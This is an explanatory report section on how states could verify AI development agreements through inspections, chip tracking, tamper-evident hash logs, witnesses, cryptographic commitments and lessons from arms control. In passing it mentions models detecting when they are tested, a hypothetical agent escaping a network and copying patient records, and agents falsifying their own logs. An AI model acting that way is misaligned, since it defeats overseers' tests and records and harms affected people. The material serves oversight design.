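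Interviews can produce evidence even when no employee wants to come forward. Verifiers put agreed questions to several employees and compare their answers with each other and with the company's logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. If representatives of both parties attend, both can keep the same transcript and agree on what was said, though the answers may still be false. Lie detectors would not help much because scientists have not established that they are reliable, although American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen their staff. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

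National intelligence is the most mature of the six sources and the hardest to share. Governments already use satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, none of which requires the other side's cooperation. But a government that publishes an intercepted message may lose access to later ones. Governments are therefore likely to enter a question in the record, such as why a site uses so much electricity, and the other party cannot check the secret evidence behind it.

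All three sources would weaken if AI systems took over more of the work, because fewer people would know about a violation. Some people would probably still know, including managers and those who build data centres.

### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about the near future than the state of the chips would suggest. Most of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for them.

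Evidence of where chips are could come from the chips themselves or from inspectors. A chip could measure how long signals take to travel between it and servers in known places, then sign the result with a secret key. This would reveal only a rough location and require no visits, but it works only if nobody can extract the key. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. The parties could begin inspections as soon as they agreed to them. Their record would contain a signed count and the camera footage, much like New START's inspection reports.

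Access can also help with a limit on training. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. Existing equipment would need only minor changes, but the parties would have to keep monitoring the site afterwards.

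This approach replaces a technical obstacle with a political one. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement to succeed. The US–China incident channel, for example, gives neither side the right to enter a building. An inspector who counts chips and cables can help enforce a limit on large training runs, but learns very little from the same visit about whether a company tested its model honestly.

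### Chips outside the monitored sites

One of the four checks on a declaration is a search for data centres that a party left off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the hardware measures in eight proposals, from cameras and inspectors to export controls, and sorted them by purpose. Some prevent monitored sites from breaking the rules, some ensure that new chips go to monitored sites, and some help find chips that are already outside those sites. The proposals focus mostly on sites already under monitoring.

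New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but the large data centres it had identified contained only about 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for the biggest sites, so inspectors with access to company records should find more.

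Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail first if dangerous models come to need less computing power. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and a shared register of chips could not work without an answer.

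### Promises that leave few traces

A promise to limit large training runs is comparatively easy to check, because breaking it takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months. Many of the promises that companies and governments have discussed involve testing or internal conduct, and breaking those may leave nothing that a camera or a power meter could record.

| Promise | Physical trace of a breach | Evidence that could enter the record |
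|---|---|---|
| Declare all large data centres | A building with cooling equipment and a large power supply | Satellite images, chip registers, inspection reports |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Thousands of chips working for weeks | Power readings, compute accounts, repeated segments of training |
| Test a model before releasing it | Almost none | The test log, an evaluator's report, a repeat of the test |
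| Restrict a model's use inside the company | Almost none, because the same chips may also serve customers | Usage logs, staff reports |
| Stop certain kinds of research | Sometimes a few chips | Staff interviews, research plans, code and experiment records |

Testing is the easiest of the last three to check, because an outsider can repeat a test. Scher and Thiergart point out that the outsider must first confirm that the tested model is the one the company uses. Even then, a good result may prove little, because some models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested.

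A company's internal use of a model is harder to verify. Power readings may show whether chips were training a model or running one, but they are too coarse to reveal a prohibited use. If a company promised not to let a model write code for its successor, the other party would need the logs of what employees and other programs had asked the model to do.

Breaches of research limits leave the fewest traces. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that developers worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites can reliably detect computing clusters only at more than a thousand times that scale. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Inspectors who already monitor large clusters can review the training code there for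 methods that were unknown when the agreement began.

The 28 mechanisms for checking research limits in Scher's catalogue rely heavily on people and paperwork. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves, five with the use of monitored chips, and three with keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and written attestations are ready now. In an attestation, perhaps five employees from different divisions declare that no prohibited research is under way. Attestations cost little, but a competent state could easily produce false ones.

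Other mechanisms create evidence that would not otherwise exist. If companies must register their research plans in advance, an unregistered experiment is a breach whatever its subject. Companies could also be required to keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs for inspectors to sample. Full-time auditors could watch the work itself, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. With these measures, A could show B that a company had registered 40 projects and that auditors had followed each one, but not that no unregistered project existed elsewhere.

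An unexpected improvement in a company's models might also suggest that someone had continued the research. This is weak evidence, because researchers cannot accurately predict how much a model should improve with a given amount of computing power and data. It could justify an investigation, but not a finding of a breach.

The mechanisms that come closest to covering research are also the most intrusive. They include monitoring software on employees' computers and AI systems that read all of a company's code. Scher warns that a government could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, so the agreement would have to limit what inspectors collect as well as what companies do.

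### Less time to respond as computing power grows

Evidence is useful only if it arrives while the other party can still act on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time left to act shrinks during an agreed pause in AI development. In its scenario, a follower is six months behind the leading country. Both stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

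If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as it catches up. If the follower waits before cheating, the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but it has more chips and can catch up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it waits one year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

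Suppose the parties designed their monitoring to detect a violation within ten months. This is fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the evidence would arrive more than a month after the follower had caught up.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would be willing to pay for. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month and the other side has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a violation in time is

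1 − e^(−mw)

With the payoffs in Gan's example, secret development stops being worthwhile once this chance reaches 32%. At the start, when *w* is 12 months, a rate of 0.032 findings per month is enough. After two years, the same monitoring would give only a 17% chance, and the rate would have to rise to 0.067. But monitoring costs money, and above a rate of 0.056 the two countries would rather have no agreement. The required rate reaches that limit after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting.

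Gan chose the payoffs, the monitoring cost and the growth of computing power as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. It leaves out the false alarms that did so much damage in the repeated games, and it assumes the common evidence that a shared record is supposed to provide. The 32% threshold only removes the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

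The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive for the follower, even if the lead is temporary. In Gan's main example, a leader that completes the planned 36-month pause before resuming work still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final result matters to the two governments, the follower's secret programme would not be decisive and the shrinking window would matter much less. However, the follower catches up sooner when the countries are more alike. With as much computing power as the leader, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost but not at half that cost.

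The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates, and it also applies to compute accounting. If A's declared computing power doubled every six months, the same percentage error would cover 16 times as many operations after two years. Reporting intervals would also need to shrink. New START required full updates every six months, but by the end of the second year, the follower in Gan's main example would need less time than that to catch up. A pause lasting several years would therefore need a schedule, agreed at the start, for more frequent reports and more precise measurements.

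## Keeping one unaltered record and protecting secrets

Frequent reports are useful only if nobody can secretly rewrite the old ones. Suppose A's government is embarrassed by its March entry and, in June, changes the time at which a company noticed an escaped agent. B still has the original, but a neutral inspector who sees two different copies cannot tell which government made the change. A tamper-evident log removes this doubt because its structure lets readers detect any later change to an entry. The same mathematics can commit one side to the content of an entry that it wants to keep secret for now.

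### Building the log

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a 64-character code that begins with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence gives a code that begins with ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

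In the simplest log, each new entry includes the hash of the one before it. If A alters entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. A can update the hash in entry 4, but that changes entry 4's own hash, so entry 5 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A change to the last entry goes undetected because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. The linked hashes exposed nine of the edits but not the one to the final action.

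Checking an old entry in this kind of log also means going through every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The computer hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes together in pairs until only one is left. This code, the root, depends on every entry.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so the example below uses two-digit codes and a toy rule for combining them. The rule multiplies the left code by 3 and the right code by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. For entries 1 and 2, this gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 62 = 476, so the code for the pair is 76. Such a simple rule would be easy to cheat, but a real log follows the same steps.

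| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 14, 62, 35, 81, 27, 90, 46, 58 |
| Pairs | 76 (entries 1–2), 72 (3–4), 11 (5–6), 44 (7–8) |
| Groups of four | 32 (entries 1–4), 41 (5–8) |
| Root | 83 |

Suppose A runs the log, and an inspector has only the text of entry 3 and the root, 83. To prove that the entry is in the log, A sends three codes: 81 for entry 4, 76 for entries 1–2 and 41 for entries 5–8. The inspector calculates the code of entry 3, which is 35, and combines it with 81 to get 72. Then 76 and 72 give 32, and 32 and 41 give 83. This matches the root, so the inspector has confirmed that the entry is in the log without seeing the text of any other entry.

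If A had altered entry 3 so that its code became 36, the same steps would give 75, then 53, then a root of 46 instead of 83, and the inspector would know that the text was not the original. The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one code. A proof needs three codes for eight entries and 20 for a million.

A can also prove that the log has only grown. When the log had six entries, its root was 73, made by combining 32 (entries 1–4) with 11 (entries 5–6). An inspector who saved that root receives three codes from A: 32, 11 and 44. The inspector combines 32 with 11 to get the old root, 73, then combines 11 with 44 to get 41, and 32 with 41 to get the new root, 83. Both roots are computed from the same 32 and 11, so A has not changed, removed or reordered the first six entries.

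Finally, A signs each root with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, so A can't deny having issued that root. Real logs also mark the codes of entries differently from the codes of pairs, as *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of codes as an entry.

A correction has to be a new entry, since changing the old one would change the root. The specimen entry on the hospital was in its third version, and the log would keep all three. Two governments with complete copies could compare them line by line. The tree is more useful for a third party allowed to see only one entry, and for the large files behind the entries, such as an agent's transcript.

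### Split views and witnesses

The operator of a log can sign different versions of it and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. For example, A could show an inspector a log in which the date it notified B is 5 March, in time for the deadline, and show B a log with the true date, 7 March. Each version has a valid root and passes every test described so far. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created split logs in their experiment, neither the linked hashes nor the tree detected any of them.

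The readers can expose a split view by sending each other the signed roots they have received. If A has signed two different roots for a log of eight entries, the signatures prove that it cheated. If the inspector's version has eight entries and B's has ten, they can ask A to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one, which A cannot do. The readers need to exchange roots through a channel that A does not control.

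They can also rely on witnesses. A witness is an independent organisation that signs a new root only after receiving proof that the log has only grown since the last root it saw. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. With three witnesses and two required signatures, A could still split the log if one dishonest witness signed both versions and the two honest witnesses each saw and signed a different one. With four witnesses and three required signatures, the log could continue with one witness absent, and two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both.

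Bindschaedler and colleagues instead post their roots on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain and no single operator can rewrite. This caught every split log in their test. They estimated that posting one root for every 100 actions would cost $2.30 for 100,000 actions on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They think this mainly benefits organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. Two governments can name their witnesses in the agreement, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

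With either method, an operator can still rewrite whatever it has entered since the last published root. If an agent takes one action per second and a root is published after every 1,000 actions, the operator can rewrite up to about 17 minutes of entries. The shared record would have far fewer entries, so the parties could publish a root after each one.

### Proving who sent and received a message

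Parties may also disagree about messages, with A saying it sent a notification and B saying nothing arrived. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel call these "he-said-she-said situations" in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*. Their later paper, *PeerReview* (2007), describes a system they built that resolves such disputes between computers whose owners do not trust each other.

In PeerReview, every computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. When A's computer sends a message, it attaches a signed hash of its log, including the entry for that message. B's computer must log the message and return a receipt with a signed hash of its own log. Each side now has the other's signature on everything the other has logged up to that point. Other computers act as witnesses. They collect the signatures, check that each computer has kept only one log, and rerun its software on the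 logged inputs to see whether it should have sent the messages it did.

The system gives two guarantees. First, if a fault affects an honest computer, all honest computers eventually either obtain proof against a faulty one or suspect it for as long as it fails to answer. The faulty computer they identify may be an accomplice that passed on a bad message. Second, nobody can produce valid proof against an honest computer, and an honest computer can clear itself of suspicion by answering.

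In the dispute about the notification, A can show B's signed receipt, so B can no longer claim that the message never came. If B did not send a receipt, A gives the message to the witnesses, who forward it to B. If B still does not respond, the witnesses suspect B but cannot prove a fault, because the network may have failed. B can end the suspicion by acknowledging the message. New START's numbered messages could reveal that one was missing, while a signed receipt also proves that the recipient had the message.

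PeerReview works only if, for every computer, either it or at least one of its witnesses is honest, which is a good reason to let both governments choose witnesses. The software must also always respond the same way to the same inputs. AI models often don't, so witnesses could not check an agent's decisions simply by running it again. They could check whether fixed rules were followed, such as sending a notification within 72 hours of a logged alarm.

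Even a perfect check of whether participants followed the rules can miss problems. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which no one could disprove from its log alone. They also describe a storage network in which users choose how much space to contribute. If the rules allow zero, a user who contributes nothing has followed them, even if the designers intended otherwise. An AI safety agreement would have the same problem if it let companies decide which tests to report.

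### What it costs to record AI agents

Computing power is not a serious obstacle for the shared record itself. For comparison, New START produced only about six notifications a day. The agents' own logs, which would supply much of the evidence, are far larger because an agent may take thousands of actions in one test.

The proofs stay small even for such logs. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to log the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, and Zhang notes that it covers billions of them. Zhang also cites research by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof. Zhang's own recorder for AI agents, PunkGo, handled about 400 actions per second on a desktop computer. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

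Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a protected log took a median of 47.6 millionths of a second for each action and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20.3 millionths of a second and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Protection roughly doubled both time and storage, but the logging time was still negligible next to the time an agent spends on most actions.

Saving every record safely is slower. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) tested a recorder that signs a receipt for each decision on an AI request. It handled 27,193 requests per second when it left the records in the computer's temporary memory, but only about 242 when it waited for each record to reach the disk. The faster setting can lose the latest records in a power cut, and those might include the moments when an agent escaped. Beshane's receipts therefore show whether the record has reached the disk.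 If each agent took one action per second, the slower setting would cover about 240 agents on that machine.

The three recorders are prototypes, and their developers tested them mainly on single computers with artificial tasks. Running them across a company's whole network could be much harder. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested another recorder on 314 machines in ten regions. It lost no records, but it could accept only 61.6 per second, and some records took more than 26 seconds.

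### What a log can prove

A log proves what someone entered and roughly when. The witnesses' signatures are better evidence of the timing than the time written in the entry, which is only a claim. If the root they signed at noon on Monday does not cover the entry and the root they signed at noon on Tuesday does, someone added the entry during those 24 hours.

The log does not prove that its entries are true. Zhang's recorder accepts an agent's account of its actions without checking it. In NovaFabric, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that no later check would detect this. An agent with access to the log might also falsify it. A valid root hash does not show that the record is complete either, because hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody entered.

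### When proof of compliance exposes a weakness

The more evidence A gives B, the easier it is for B to check A's conduct, but some of that evidence may also help B attack A. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to deter secret cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather use the information against the other.

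In their model, state A might secretly arm and state B monitors it. Suppose they are dividing something worth 10 in total over time. Without an agreement, B attacks or starts an arms race, which leaves B with 6 and A with 3 and destroys the remaining 1. If A finished arming before B could react, A would get 8. An attempt reduces A's payoff by 0.18 and has a 20% chance of success in each round. Each side values the next round at 90% of the present one.

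With these invented numbers, Coe and Vaynman's condition for A to keep its word is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.18

where *t* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt before it succeeds. On the left is the most A can lose, which is the 1 that the agreement saves, weighted by the chance that the cheating comes to light. It comes to light either when A succeeds and reveals its new weapons or when monitoring detects the attempt. On the right is what A can expect to gain, less the cost. The gain from success is 5, the difference between 8 and 3. Monitoring must therefore detect at least 75% of unfinished attempts.

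The second requirement limits what else B may learn. With the same numbers, the agreement fails if B learns enough about A's defences from monitoring to raise the value of an attack from 6 to more than 6.2, because no division of the 10 would then satisfy both sides. If monitoring revealed only whether A was arming, the two governments could always find a workable level of monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful agreement of that time covered large warships, which governments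 could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections when the risk seemed small, as in the second round of talks on the INF Treaty.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending resulted from the conflict over monitoring. The model leaves out false alarms, which could also make an agreement fail.

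The conflict is worse when other secrets are in the same place as the evidence. Inspecting a military base may reveal a great deal, while inspecting a civilian factory in a country with a free press reveals little that is new. Coe and Vaynman also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because they are not large objects that a satellite can tell apart from civilian ones. In the hospital case, the transcript that shows what the agent did also contains working attack code. Signed roots and short proofs help by letting A show that a record is authentic without handing over all of it.

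### Sealing an entry and opening it later

With a cryptographic commitment, A can keep an entry secret from B but cannot change it before B checks it. A writes the entry, adds a long random number, hashes the two together, and puts only the hash in the shared log. To open the entry, A reveals the text and the random number, and B checks that they give the same hash.

The random number prevents guessing. If A hashed only the number of chips at a site, and B knew that number was below a million, B could use an ordinary computer to hash every possible number in about a second and find the one that matched.

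Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A state may refuse to list all its weapons and sites at the start of negotiations because an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Under their scheme, the state commits to a complete list at once but reveals it in stages, while inspectors check each part and diplomats continue to negotiate. Their example was the possible nuclear disarmament of North Korea.

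The table shows how A might use such an escrow to declare 20 large data centres, five of which are on military bases.

| Date | What A does | What B can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | A puts 20 commitments in the log and opens 15 of them. | B knows that A has declared 20 sites and can read 15 entries. Witnesses have signed the root. |
| 1 March 2029 | B chooses sealed entry 17. A has ten days to open it. | The log still contains the original commitment for entry 17. |
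| 8 March 2029 | A sends the text, which gives a location and 8,000 chips, with the random number. | The text and the number give the hash from January 2028, so A wrote the entry before it knew which one B would choose. |
| 20 March 2029 | A lets inspectors into the site. | The inspectors count the chips and compare the total with 8,000. |

If one of the five sealed entries were false, opening one at random would have a 20% chance of exposing it, and opening three would have a 60% chance. A also has to open a matching entry if B's satellites find a large data centre that is not among the 15 open entries. If no sealed entry matches, the declaration was incomplete, and A cannot add the missing site to the January root.

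The escrow makes Coe and Vaynman's second requirement easier to meet, because B learns about the military sites one at a time and A can stop if relations worsen. But B cannot use a sealed entry until A opens it, so sealing suits declarations better than urgent warnings. If an entry describes a software flaw through which agents are escaping, for example, B needs to read it immediately.

### Checking a secret without receiving a copy

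Some disputes need to be settled before one side is willing to show the other its evidence. For example, the missing part of the transcript might show whether the agent in the hospital case copied the records of 212 patients. There are several ways to check this without giving B the complete transcript.

The parties could store the transcript on a computer that neither can access alone, in a room that both sides lock and seal. A program they have agreed on would search the transcript for the 212 names and print only the number of matches. The trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for checking AI training could run such a search. Both sides would need to examine the hardware for hidden functions, and the host country could still seize the room by force.

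A has already offered a simpler solution, letting the inspector read the transcript at the company's offices. This requires almost no preparation, and a person may notice something that no search program would look for. But the inspector will still know the attack code afterwards, and B has to accept the inspector's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

A third method is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets A convince B that a statement about a hidden file is true without revealing anything else. A might prove that the transcript behind a particular hash in the log contains none of the 212 names. This resembles the neutron detector, which distinguished two missiles without showing the design of their warheads. Such proofs are not ready for ordinary use with agent logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them to future work, and Beshane removed them from an earlier design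 because the released software did not reproduce the published performance.

| Method | What B learns | Whom or what B must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly secured computer | The result of an agreed search | The hardware and the room's protection | Costly to set up, and the host can seize it |
| Restricted inspection | The inspector's conclusion | The inspector | The inspector remembers the secrets |
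| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one exact statement is true | The mathematics and the software | Immature, and limited to questions that a program can answer |

All three methods can give a wrong answer if A supplies a doctored transcript. The company should therefore put the transcript's hash in the log as soon as a test ends. To cheat, it would then have to falsify the transcript before logging the hash, without knowing which parts B would later ask about.

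B also cannot tell from its incomplete copy whether the company removed only the attack code. If the company had hashed the transcript line by line in a Merkle tree, B could confirm that every line it received was original and see where lines were missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each agent action with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor three actions out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. NovaFabric removes secrets such as passwords and adds a signed statement that it has done so. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili repaired its rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of credential planted in a test and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. A program that recognises passwords may still miss attack code, which has no standard form.

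### Keys, retention and refusal

The parties need one set of keys for signing roots and another for opening secret entries. When they conclude the agreement, they should exchange in person the public keys for checking signatures. If a key arrives with the signature it checks, a forger could have supplied both. Someone might also steal A's secret signing key, or A might falsely report a theft to disown an entry. The agreement could hold A responsible for every root signed with that key before A reported the theft.

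For a secret entry, A should give B an encrypted copy at once and keep the key. If B held only a hash, a fire in A's archive could destroy the evidence, because a hash can show that a text existed but cannot restore it. A could still lose the key, by accident or on purpose. To guard against this, A could divide the key among three trustees so that any two can rebuild it. No trustee could then open the entry alone, and the key could still be rebuilt if one piece were lost. But two trustees could open the entry without A's consent, which A may not accept if it gives the location of a military site. In that case, A would have to keep the only key and agree that losing it counts as refusing to open the entry.

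The design of the keys also affects how much A reveals by accident. In the system of Bindschaedler and colleagues, one key for each batch of actions generates the keys for the individual actions, so an auditor who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read everything in the batch.

How long the parties need to keep evidence depends on how late a dispute may arise. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least. In their system, proof of a fault remains valid after the computer has deleted the old log, but a suspicion without proof may lapse. Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the escrow in the table, where A opened entry 17 after 14 months. The parties could keep the evidence for several years after the agreement ends.

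Hashes can also become unsafe over such a long time. PeerReview used one called SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 code. If the parties expect a hash to weaken, they should rehash the old log with a stronger one and have the witnesses sign the new root while the old hash is still reliable.

Some evidence should not last that long. The hospital's files contain patients' names, and keeping them in a log that nobody can edit would conflict with rules on deleting personal data. One answer is to put only hashes in the log, encrypt the files, and destroy the keys when the data has to be deleted. With the batch system, this means destroying the batch key too, because it could be used to recreate the other keys. Both governments should approve this, since destroying the keys makes the evidence unreadable.

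The agreement must also specify what happens if A refuses to open an entry. Baker and colleagues mention two options: the other party can presume that A is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation of procedure. The first option is risky because the presumption can be wrong. Iraq's obstruction looked like proof of active weapons programmes that it no longer had, and this contributed to the war in 2003.

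Under the second option, A breaks its duty to open entry 17 if it misses the ten-day deadline, but its declaration of the site counts only as "not shown". B can respond to the refusal without claiming to know what the entry says. A could avoid the breach by offering an agreed substitute, such as a visit by a neutral inspector. If A opens the entry a month late and the text is accurate, the log will show both a true declaration and a missed deadline.

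## Detecting what a party leaves out

When A refuses to open a sealed entry, B still knows that the entry exists. A can hide more by never making the entry. Selective reporting means leaving out, delaying or recasting events to make the record favour the reporting party, and a tamper-proof log does not prevent it. B therefore has to judge what A's silence means and look for other evidence that A had something to report.

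### Four forms of selective reporting

In the hospital case, selective reporting by A could take four forms:

- **Omission:** A learns that the agent logged in to the hospital's server and makes no entry. B can discover this only from evidence outside A's control.
- **Delay:** A makes an accurate entry three months later. The dates expose the delay, provided that A is honest about when it learned of the login.
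- **Favourable classification:** A makes an entry on time but files it as a "network configuration error", a type that neither government follows up. Every fact in it may be correct.
- **Withdrawal of data:** A has been sending B the isolated network's traffic log every hour, and the feed stops on the night of the escape. B notices the gap at once but cannot tell what happened during it.

An honest party can do any of these things by accident. It may not know about the event, its investigation may be slow, its staff may misjudge what happened, or a cable may break. B has difficulty telling these cases from deliberate ones.

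### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a buyer can learn a lot from a seller's silence. In their models, the seller knows how good its product is and can prove it but cannot lie. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that had between zero and four serious incidents last year, with each number equally likely. The company can prove the number to the government or stay silent, and it wants the government to believe the number is low.

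If the government assumed that silent companies had the average of two incidents, companies with none or one would gain by proving it. The silent companies would then have two, three or four incidents, an average of three, so companies with two would gain by disclosing as well. That would leave companies with three or four, an average of 3.5, so those with three would disclose too. Only companies with four incidents would have no reason to disclose, so the government is right to treat silence as the worst case.

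In 1985 Ronald Dye changed one assumption by letting the seller have no information and no way to prove that it has none. Suppose half of the companies have never searched their test logs. Companies that know they had zero, one or two incidents still disclose, but those with three or four can now hide among the companies that don't know. The government's best estimate for a silent company is about 2.4 incidents, which is lower than the true number for any company that is hiding. If 90% of companies have searched their logs, the estimate for a silent company rises to about 3.3, and a company with three incidents does better to disclose. A rule that makes companies search their logs therefore reduces hiding, even if it doesn't require them to disclose what they find.

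Both models assume a suspicious reader. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no disclosure were not suspicious enough, and senders with bad news profited from staying silent.

### Stations that stopped transmitting

An explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia on 8 August 2019 killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Russia hosts seven of the test-ban network's radionuclide stations. The two nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, according to The Independent. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven were still sending data by 13 August, though two more had resumed by 20 August. Russian officials spoke of "communication and network issues".

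Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. As a rough illustration, if each station independently had a 5% chance of being out of order in a given week, the chance that at least five of the seven would be out together is about 1 in 166,000. This makes five separate breakdowns implausible, but it doesn't rule out a single fault in a shared network, which is roughly what Russia claimed. Such a fault would have had to begin by coincidence two days after the accident, at the two nearest stations.

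So the silence was good evidence that someone had switched the stations off, but it did not show why. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to hide the design of a nuclear-powered engine. Russia's weather service later reported that four radioactive isotopes had been found in a nearby city. The isotopes confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but revealed little else.

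Russia also classified the site in its own favour. A 1986 convention requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Webb reports that Russia told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the convention did not apply, because the site was not a facility for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. A deputy foreign minister added that sending data to the test-ban network was "strictly voluntary". An AI agreement could avoid that argument by requiring parties to send data and setting a time limit for repairs. A gap in the data longer than that limit would then be a breach, whatever the cause.

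### Reports that many countries never send

A party's failure to report is much weaker evidence of concealment when honest parties often fail to report too. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and widened the exchange in 1991. The treaty has more than 180 members, but until the early 2020s, fewer than half usually sent a report in any given year. Many of those that don't report lack the staff to collect the data.

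The United Nations set up a register of conventional arms in December 1991. The UN asks governments to report each year on their imports and exports of seven types of weapon, including tanks, warships and missiles. At least 170 members have reported at least once, but only 72 of the 192 members reported in 2010.

A hypothetical calculation shows why a missing voluntary report is weaker evidence of concealment than an outage like the one at the Russian stations. Suppose 5% of countries have something to hide. If 90% of those countries skip a voluntary report, but 45% of honest countries do too, the probability that a silent country is hiding something is only about 10%. Now suppose a country with something to hide has a 50% chance of switching off its stations, while an honest country has a 0.1% chance of losing several at once. After such an outage, the probability that the country is hiding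 something is about 96%.

A country with something to hide may prefer to send a report that leaves it out. The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's information exchange from 1987 without revealing that it had a large offensive programme, which Russia acknowledged in its 1992 report. Even if every member had sent a report, that would not have helped the others detect the omission, because they had no way to check the contents.

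### A banned gas in the air

Outside measurement can expose an omission even when the reports look complete. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, banned the production of the gas CFC-11 worldwide from 2010, and governments report their production each year. Global emissions should have kept falling, but they began to rise in 2013, although no country had reported any new production. Scientists published the discovery in 2018.

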